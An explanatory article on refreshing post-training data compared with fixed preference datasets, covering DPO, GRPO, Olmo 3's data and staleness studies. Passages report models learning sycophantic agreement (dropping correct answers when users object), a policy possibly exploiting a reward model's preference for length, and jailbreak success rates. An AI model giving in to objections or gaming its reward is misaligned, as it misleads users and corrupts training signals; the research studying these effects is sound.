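# Refreshing and expanding fine-tuning data during post-training, compared with fixed preference datasets

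## What a fine-tuning dataset contains and which parts can change

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, the stage that follows, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of prompts, responses, and judgements of those responses. They can build this dataset once and leave it fixed. The usual example is a fixed preference dataset, where every prompt comes with one response marked as better and one marked as worse. Developers can also refresh and expand the data as the model changes, by having the current model write new responses, having a person or program judge old responses again, or adding new prompts.

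Post-training methods use responses in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given response. Preference training takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores come from either a reward model, a second model trained on human or AI judgements, or a verifier, a program that checks a response against a reference answer or a test. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model trained to reason at length, describes using both. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems, it runs the code on prepared test cases. Where no such check exists, reward models score helpfulness and safety.

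Developers have long combined stored and fresh data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, describes the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The developers first used supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 mostly human-written examples, then trained a reward model on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts. They collected both datasets beforehand. In the last stage, the model wrote its own responses to some 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. Recipes now have many more stages. For several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, developers trained specialist models and merged their skills into one model through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes the responses and the specialists supply the training signal.

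Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy is this distribution over responses, and training makes some responses more likely and others less likely. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy during training.

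### Prompt, responses and label

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training example as an input *x* (the prompt), an output *y* (one or more responses), and a signal *z* attached to the output (the label). The label may be, for example, a preference between two responses, a score, a verdict of correct or incorrect, or a separate verdict on each step of a solution.

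Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for the open-source post-training library TRL, gives a toy preference example with three columns. The prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". There is no separate label column because the names of the two response columns show which response was preferred. For GRPO, a reinforcement learning method explained below, TRL takes a dataset of prompts only, because the responses are generated during the run. Anyone can turn a preference dataset into a prompt-only one by deleting the two response columns. TRL has no conversion in the other direction, because a prompt-only dataset lacks the responses and labels.

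A developer can keep or renew each part separately, within limits. The policy can write new responses to existing prompts, and existing responses can get new labels from a better reward model or a changed rule about what counts as a good answer. An old label does not carry over to a new response, so new responses always need judging, and a new prompt needs both responses and judgements. An experiment on fresh responses therefore has to keep the same judge. If the reward model also changes, nobody can tell whether the new responses or the new standard made the difference.

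### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method for training on stored preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the objective used in earlier preference-based reinforcement learning, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

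Rafailov and colleagues then solved this equation for the reward. The reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the best policy's probability and the reference model's probability, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. They put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, and the loss that remains has no separate reward model in it:

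$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_c) - \log \rho(y_r)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>c</sub> the chosen response and *y*<sub>r</sub> the rejected one. π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives to response *y* after prompt *x*, where θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the reference model. The ratio ρ(*y*) measures how much more or less probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Training averages this loss over the pairs in the dataset.

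According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, TRL by default uses the policy from before DPO training as the reference model. Some developers replace the reference model with a newer copy of the policy during training. This changes the baseline used in the loss, but not the prompts, responses or labels.

An update on one pair raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the policy, measured against the reference, still ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so, as Lambert points out, it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the log-probability of the rejected response falls further.

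The formula has no term for where the two responses came from. To compute it, a developer needs two texts and their probabilities under two models, so the policy does not have to generate anything. The texts may come from the policy itself, an older version of it, another company's model or a person. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage of DPO when another model supplies the responses. The origin may still affect the result. The original recipe samples both responses from the reference model. For public datasets whose source model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between it and the source model.

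### The GRPO advantage

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, starts from a prompt without responses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes a group of *G* responses to the same prompt, a reward model or a verifier scores each one, and the method compares every score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

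Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward of response *i*, mean is the average reward of the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread around that average. The result, *A*<sub>i</sub>, is the *advantage* of the response. The update raises the probability of the tokens in a response if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

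The group average in GRPO replaces a separate network used in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO derives. That network is about the same size as the policy and learns to predict the expected reward. Versions of the GRPO formula differ slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero when all rewards are equal. Lanchantin and colleagues subtract the mean and leave out the division.

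GRPO normally needs recent responses from the policy because it is designed to raise the average reward of the policy's current outputs, and it uses a group of responses as a sample of those outputs. Responses from another model would reflect that model's average reward instead. They would also include texts that the policy rarely produces, which would be weighted as if they were typical. To correct for small differences between the current policy and the slightly older one that generated the responses, GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. It clips this ratio so that a large mismatch cannot produce a very large update.

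The limits of the correction are less clear. Lanchantin and colleagues note that its proof in PPO relies on a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response, so they used GRPO only with responses from the current weights. DeepSeek-AI allowed slightly older responses when training *DeepSeek-R1*. It generated 8,192 responses per round, split them into 16 batches of 512, and used each batch for one update. By the last batch, the policy had been updated 15 times since it generated the responses.

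### Offline, semi-online and online training

Lanchantin and colleagues put these arrangements on a single scale. During training, one copy of the model generates responses and another learns from them. The developer periodically replaces the generator's weights with the learner's, and *s* is the number of updates between replacements.

- In *offline* training *s* is infinite. The generator never receives new weights, and the responses are the same at the end of the run as at the start.
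- In *semi-online* training *s* is finite and greater than 1. Lanchantin and colleagues chose values of 5, 10 and 100.
- In *online* training *s* equals 1, and the latest version of the policy writes every response.

By this measure the *DeepSeek-R1* schedule has *s* = 16, although most descriptions would class it as online. Iterative DPO, an older practice, is also semi-online. The developer trains on the entire dataset, generates new responses with the resulting model, and trains again, so *s* is the number of updates in one pass through the data. A larger *s* makes computation easier to organise because the generator can answer all the prompts in an interval in parallel without waiting for the learner, but the responses are older when they are used for training.

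Responses are *on-policy* if the current policy produced them and *off-policy* if they come from anywhere else, including earlier versions of the same model. Zhao and colleagues treat the origin of the responses as separate from whether the dataset stays fixed. If a developer samples a preference dataset from the starting policy and then trains offline, the data is on-policy for the first update. The policy then changes while the responses stay the same, so the data becomes off-policy, slightly at first and more as training continues.

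### One prompt through two passes

One example prompt is "A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many are left?", with the reference answer 27. At the start of training, the policy often adds 3 and 12 instead of multiplying them, then subtracts 9 and answers 6. Later in training, it rarely makes that mistake, but it occasionally adds the 9 rolls sold instead of subtracting them and answers 45. The figures below are invented for illustration and use β = 0.1 and groups of four responses.

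| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pair: final answers | 27 chosen, 6 rejected | 27 chosen, 6 rejected |
| DPO loss on the stored pair | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Regenerated responses: final answers | 27, 6, 6, 6 | 27, 27, 27, 45 |
| Verifier's rewards | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| GRPO advantages | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

On the first pass over the stored pair, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios in the DPO loss equal 1, their logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Suppose that by the second pass the rejected response has become a thousand times less probable and the chosen one is as probable as before. The loss falls to 0.41, and the weight on the update drops from one half to one third. Because the pair hasn't changed, training still lowers the probability of an answer of 6 that the policy now almost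 never gives, and no example in the file shows the answer of 45.

When responses are regenerated, the new mistake enters the data as soon as the policy makes it in a sampled response. On the second pass, its advantage is −1.73, the largest in magnitude. The correct solution has a reward of 1 on both passes, but its advantage shrinks from 1.73 to 0.58 because correct answers are no longer rare in the group. The prompt, the reference answer and the verifier's rule stay the same.

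The difference between the two runs does not depend on GRPO. A developer can also train with DPO on regenerated responses, using a correct response from each group as the chosen one and an incorrect response as the rejected one. On the second pass, the pair would be a 27 and the 45. Only the texts put into the loss formula would differ.

*Regenerating responses* is the first of three operations on a dataset. The prompt stays, the policy writes new answers to it, and the judge scores them. *Relabelling* keeps the texts and computes their labels again. If the developer decided that a solution must show its working, a stored response containing only the number 27 could go from chosen to rejected. *Adding prompts* puts new problems into the pool, such as one in which the baker sells a third of the rolls. Each new problem needs responses and either a reference answer or some other source of judgement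 before the policy can learn from it.

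## How a fixed preference dataset is built and how it ages

To build a fixed preference dataset, developers collect prompts, sample responses from a pool of models, have a judge score the responses, pair a better response with a worse one, filter the pairs, and freeze the result. The Allen Institute for AI documented these steps for Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 or 32 billion parameters that it released with their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one preference dataset for the Think models, which reason at length before they answer, and another for the Instruct models, which answer directly.

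### Olmo 3's preference data

The Instruct dataset has 259,922 prompts. Most come from the collection the developers had already used for supervised fine-tuning. These include about 42,000 programming tasks, 27,000 maths problems, 27,000 safety prompts and 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Another 22,303 prompts come from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset from 2023.

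The developers produced the pairs in three ways. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same data, gives the approximate counts. Qwen3 in the table is a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, and the number after the name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
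|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger over weaker model | 125,000 | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B |
| GPT-judged | 125,000 | Winner among responses from a pool of 23 models | Worst-scored response |
| Multi-turn | 10,000 | GPT-4o or Qwen3 32B | GPT-3.5 or Qwen3 0.6B |

No judge compares the responses in the stronger-over-weaker pairs. The developers assume the larger model's response is better, which is true on average but not for every prompt. For the multi-turn pairs, they turned single prompts into conversations. In half of these, a model wrote follow-up requests, and in the other half, related questions or paraphrases came before the original prompt. The two conversations in a pair differ only in the last turn, so the label clearly refers to that turn.

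The GPT-judged pairs took several attempts. The developers started with the recipe from Olmo 2, the previous generation, but used a better judge (GPT-4.1) and newer models to write the responses. A development version of the 7B model averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks before preference training, 55.4 after training on the new data, and 55.5 after training on the old data. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the newer models were all so capable that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They then included responses from weak models in every set, which raised the average to 56.3, and used the worst-scored response as the rejected one, which raised it to 57.4. Training on the stronger-over-weaker pairs alone gave 57.6, and combining them with the GPT-judged pairs gave 60.4.

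The developers then removed chosen responses that named another company's model or dealt with irrelevant topics, such as requests for images. They left the rejected responses alone, because a flaw there may make the contrast more useful. They also removed training examples that overlapped with the benchmarks, meaning those that contained at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences. GPT judges tend to prefer longer responses and larger models tend to write them, so in a fifth of the unfiltered pairs the chosen response was longer by more than 500 tokens. In the chat and multi-turn parts, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The length filter lowered maths scores after DPO, but the model did better after the reinforcement learning that followed.

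Before freezing the data, the developers had to choose its composition and size. They compared nine hand-made mixtures of prompts with a near-uniform random sample. Intuition did not reliably predict the results, and adding more programming prompts even lowered programming scores. As the dataset grew, scores on a set of logic puzzles and on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges chat responses, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell. Scores on competition maths were still rising at that point. The developers therefore tuned the size of the dataset like any other training setting.

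### Weak responses with a clear gap

The Think dataset has 200,000 prompts, each with a chosen response from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, and both models reason before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues found that fine-tuning a development model on the chosen responses alone lowered its benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, while using DPO on the same responses paired with the rejected ones raised it to 72.9. The model could still learn from comparing the responses even though imitating the chosen ones no longer helped.

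Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesized that the gap in quality between two responses can improve a model even when neither is better than what the model already writes. They first tested this on a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three headings chosen over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Choosing two headings over three lowered the average to 1.1, and using three headings on both sides hardly changed it.

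Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on the full post-training recipe of Tülu 3, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute. Tülu 3's preference data contains responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge. They kept the roughly 271,000 prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but replaced every chosen response with one from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected response with one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

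| Model or training data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses | 57.5 |
| Starting model | 57.2 |
| After DPO, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| After DPO, original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |
| After DPO, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |

The last row is the most surprising, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B averages 45.8, more than 11 points below the model that learned from it. The size rule was a fair substitute for the judge, since GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of pairs.

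Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Two teachers label the data, and the student learns to prefer the labels of the more accurate one. Each teacher's labels pull the student partly towards the correct classifier and partly towards that teacher's own errors. Subtracting the less accurate teacher's pull from the more accurate teacher's leaves a net pull in the correct direction whenever their accuracies differ. The teachers' errors remain, but in many dimensions they rarely line up with the student's own errors, so the student improves for a while. If training continues too long, it begins to fit the teachers' mistakes.

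The quality gap between chosen and rejected responses only partly explains the results. In 21 datasets built from different pairs of Qwen models, results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Two datasets made the model being trained worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from the 32B or 14B model, so training lowered the probability of responses much better than the model's own.

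### Whether the chosen response matters more

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion with the same Tülu 3 starting model. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst. When the worst response was always rejected, using a better chosen response raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5 on UltraFeedback prompts. When the best response was always chosen, scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 regardless of which other response was rejected.

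Another experiment separated the effect of the chosen responses' quality from the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. Using higher-quality chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points. A wider gap added 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the chosen responses were also better in those comparisons. When the chosen responses were identical and only the gap changed, the gain was 0.8 to 1.4 points.

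Both studies found that once there is a clear gap between the chosen and rejected responses, widening it further helps little. They differ on how much the quality of the chosen response matters. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses helps a good deal while they are weaker than the trained model's own, but little once they reach its level. Pan and colleagues ran their experiment on the gap with UltraFeedback's original responses, which come from models of 2023 or earlier. Many of these were probably weaker than the Tülu 3 starting model's, so the experiment may largely have covered the range in which both studies expect quality to matter.

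There is a real conflict over whether the chosen responses set a ceiling. Pan and colleagues argue that they do, and derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π<sub>c</sub> and π<sub>r</sub> are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π<sub>c</sub>, and the trained model can only match its chosen responses. But developers usually set β to 0.1 or less. At 0.1, a response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its weight multiplied by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. The optimum can then exaggerate the differences between chosen and rejected responses well beyond what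 the chosen responses show, as happened with the model that wrote 81 headings after seeing examples with three. The formula is therefore compatible with delta learning, and the gains Geng and colleagues measured are evidence against the chosen responses setting a general ceiling.

### What a fixed dataset makes possible

A developer pays for a fixed dataset once and can reuse it in every later training run. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's judgements for the Tülu 3 data cost about $10,000. Fixed datasets also make experiments easier to compare. The experiments with the 21 Qwen datasets and Olmo 3's nine mixtures were informative because everything else stayed the same. In an online run, changing the learning rate also changes the responses the model writes, so two runs never train on quite the same data. Developers can also inspect a fixed dataset before training, which is how the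 Olmo team found and limited the bias towards length.

If a fault appears later, researchers can search the data for its source. Blank and colleagues did this for sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and followed each answer with objections such as "Are you sure?" The 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model gave up its answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. Reinforcement learning did not reverse the increase.

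They then retrained the model on separate parts of the preference data. The GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the increase, while the stronger-over-weaker pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels in those pairs lowered the rate to 0.6%. The likely reason is that DPO trains the policy towards whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, and Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. In 15 further runs with other pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

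Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples contain a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't give up a correct answer in any of them. A language model judge found that 5.9% of chosen and 6.4% of rejected responses agreed with the user's stated view. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. The researchers could trace the fault to a pair of models, but not to particular examples that a developer could delete. They suggest choosing models with similar rates of sycophancy, or letting a judge select from a large pool.

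The same mechanism can transfer writing habits. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a single feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts which response is the chosen one. If the model that writes the chosen responses uses the feature with probability *p*<sub>c</sub> and the other model with probability *p*<sub>r</sub>, the accuracy of the guess is

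$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

When 70% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones use bullet points, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 70% of the time. Adding prompts does not reduce this figure, because the same two models write every pair. On grade-school maths problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting scored 83% at separating chosen from rejected responses for one pair of models and 100% for another, where chance is 50%.

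A policy can therefore lower its DPO loss by learning the formatting instead of the quality. Consistent with this, Curci and colleagues found that models trained on a single pair of generators became better at telling chosen from rejected responses but gained less on benchmarks. A 1B Olmo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from data that a judge had selected from many models' responses, but lost 0.14 points with single-pair data, averaged over several pairs. Using responses from nine models without a judge improved the average for three of the four models they trained, but the results stayed well below those from judged data. They did not remove the formatting differences and train again, so the evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect.

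These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who used a single pair to match the results of the judged data on a 7B Olmo 2 model. The size of the trained model cannot fully explain the difference, because Curci and colleagues also got poor results with 7B and 8B models. In Olmo 3's own results, single-pair and judged data performed about equally well alone, and the mixture scored almost three points higher than either.

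### Two kinds of staleness

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways stored responses become outdated. *Specification staleness* occurs when the developer changes the rules for how the model should respond. If a company decides that its model should answer certain medical questions, an old dataset full of refusals still trains the model to refuse. *Capability staleness* occurs when the responses come from an older, less capable model and training on them makes the new model worse. When the Olmo team reused its earlier fine-tuning data, it guarded against this by replacing responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

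Irpan and colleagues measured the effect of capability staleness using bias-augmented consistency training. This method adds something to a plain prompt that should not affect the answer, such as a user's preference for a wrong option. The current model answers the plain prompt, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the altered prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on stored answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, without any suggestion.

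| Model | Avoids wrong suggestion: before | Older model's answers | Own answers | MMLU: before | Older model's answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 89.1 |

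Training on the models' own answers gave better results in every comparison except for a tie on sycophancy for the smallest model. The largest difference was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable model, which lost 24 points on MMLU after training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. Age may not be the only cause, since GPT-3.5 Turbo also comes from another company and writes in a different style. Irpan and colleagues leave open how much of the damage is due to style.

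The results are mixed for jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's refusals. The stored refusals came from the previous generation of the same family, Gemma 2 for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one set of harmful requests, attacks on Gemma 3 4B succeeded 88.8% of the time before training. Training on Gemma 2's refusals cut this to 3.9%, while training on the model's own refusals cut it only to 33.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with its own refusals, after which attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time, compared with 11.2% after training on the older model's.

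In each case, the data that gave more protection on this set also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Gemma 3 4B answered 81.9% of them after training on the older refusals and 92.4% after training on its own. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 87.5% and 73.1%. Neither source was clearly better. MMLU scores were 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with the older refusals, which is close to the margin of error. Responses that are one generation old seem to do much less harm than responses from a far weaker model.

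All of these were responses for the model to imitate. Preference pairs should be less sensitive to capability staleness, because the model learns from the difference between two responses. Geng and colleagues tested something close to this with UltraFeedback responses from models weaker than Llama 3. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the chosen responses lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. Preference pairs are still vulnerable to specification staleness. If a new rule makes the rejected response the better one, the pair trains the model in the wrong direction, and a clear gap between the responses makes this worse. The fall from 35% to 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped the labels shows how much the results depend on the labels.

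Stored pairs also grow less relevant to what the policy writes, which is one proposed reason online training often does better than offline. Renewing only the rejected responses does not solve this. When Pan and colleagues kept a set of high-quality chosen responses fixed and had the current policy write the rejected ones during training, the chosen responses still determined most of what the model learned. They showed mathematically that, for small β, this method is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their experiments, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback data, and 19.0 and 18.7 with a smaller dataset.

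Consistency training uses fresh responses from the model itself, so it assumes that the model already behaves well on the plain prompt. If it doesn't, training makes it behave badly on the altered prompt too. For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only requests that the model refused in plain form and answered in disguised form, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The same assumption limits how well the method can fix specification staleness. A model's own responses reflect a new rule only once the model follows that rule, so the first examples of the new behaviour have to come from another source.

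## Regenerating responses from the current model

To measure what fresh responses add on their own, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the prompts, the judge and the starting model the same and varied how often the generator received new weights. They used one loop for offline, semi-online and online training:

1. *Sample.* Take a batch of prompts from a fixed pool and have the generator, a copy of the policy, write several responses to each.
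2. *Score.* Run the verifier or the reward model on every response.
3. *Pair.* In mathematics, choose one correct response at random and reject one incorrect response. If a prompt yields only correct or only incorrect responses, skip it for now. In chat, choose the response with the highest score and reject the one with the lowest.
4. *Update.* Compute the DPO loss on these pairs and adjust the learner's weights once.
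5. *Synchronize.* After every *s* updates, copy the learner's weights to the generator, then start again.

The offline pairs also consist of the starting model's own responses, labeled by the same judge, so they are a closer control than a preference dataset of responses written by other models. The GRPO runs have no pairing step.

### From offline to online with one model

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The maths prompts came from NuminaMath, a public collection of problems with reference answers. The researchers removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which left 261,440 prompts. The table gives the accuracy on three sets of test problems, averaged over 50 solutions to each problem.

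| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO raised the Math500 score by 6.3 points, and online DPO added another 5.0. Synchronizing the generator once every 100 updates gave all of that extra gain, although at 64 prompts per batch it answers 6,400 prompts between synchronizations. The four methods with fresh responses differ by about the standard error (1.1 to 1.3 points on Math500 and around 5 on AMC23), so the results don't show which is best.

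For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat and a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B. Training ran for 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so the policy answered every prompt about 48 times. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, using two versions of GPT-4 to judge the models' responses to user requests.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
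|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(Two column headings in the paper's own version of this table appear to have changed places. The assignment here follows a later comparison in the same paper, which includes some of the same models.)

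Fresh responses made a larger difference in chat than in maths. When the generator received new weights every 10 updates (*s* = 10), the policy kept 93% to 97% of online DPO's advantage over offline DPO on three of the four measures, but only 39% on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. Training with *s* = 100 was too unstable to use in chat. One pass through the 1,000 prompts takes about 32 updates, so at *s* = 100 the generator would have answered every prompt about three times before it received new weights.

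In the maths experiments, the reference model in the DPO loss also received new weights during the semi-online and online runs but not during the offline run, which could account for some of the 5-point gain on Math500. The reference model stayed fixed in every chat run, so the chat results are cleaner evidence for fresh responses. However, the reward model tends to give long responses higher scores, and the policy's responses in chat grew longer as online training went on. The AlpacaEval scores control for length, and Lanchantin and colleagues also limited the effect by selecting checkpoints on a length-adjusted reward, but they still consider it possible that the policy exploited the reward model to some extent.

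The gains carried over poorly to other kinds of prompts. Online training on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, and training on maths alone raised the AlpacaEval score only from 32.0 to 36.2. Training on both kinds of prompts gave scores of 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. The researchers used 100,000 maths prompts and 50,000 chat prompts for that run because roughly half of the maths prompts in each batch gave no valid pair.

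### Keeping the loop stable

Online DPO sometimes failed in ways that a developer would not see in a fixed dataset. In maths, response lengths collapsed when the reference model stayed fixed, and the reward on held-out problems fell too. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones. In the failing run, the model over-exploited this correlation and produced extremely short responses, which became its next training data. When the reference model was updated along with the generator, response length grew gradually instead.

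The policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell sharply in all semi-online and online maths runs. A policy with low entropy gives nearly the same response each time, so further sampling adds little. The offline run showed no such fall, but Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the generator's responses, which in an offline run come from the unchanged starting model, so they could not have detected a fall in the model being trained. Adding a reward for entropy to the training objective did not reliably solve the problem. Entropy fell less in chat, where scores vary continuously instead of being right or wrong.

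DPO runs also diverged suddenly, but less often when epsilon was raised in Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights. Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size plus epsilon, a small constant. If epsilon is tiny, even gradients close to zero produce updates of nearly normal size, and these may be mostly noise. Raising epsilon also slowed learning, but a higher learning rate can compensate.

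Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a loss term that raises the probability of the chosen response, pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses. None of these changes made a clear difference. In their experiments, how recently the responses were generated mattered much more than the choice of loss.

### The search for an explanation

Fresh responses probably help partly because they contain the policy's current mistakes, as in the baker example. This makes sense when the judge has information that the policy lacks, as a verifier with reference answers does. The benefit is more puzzling when the judge is a reward model trained on the stored pairs, because it has no information about people's preferences beyond what the pairs contain, and the policy could have learned from the pairs directly.

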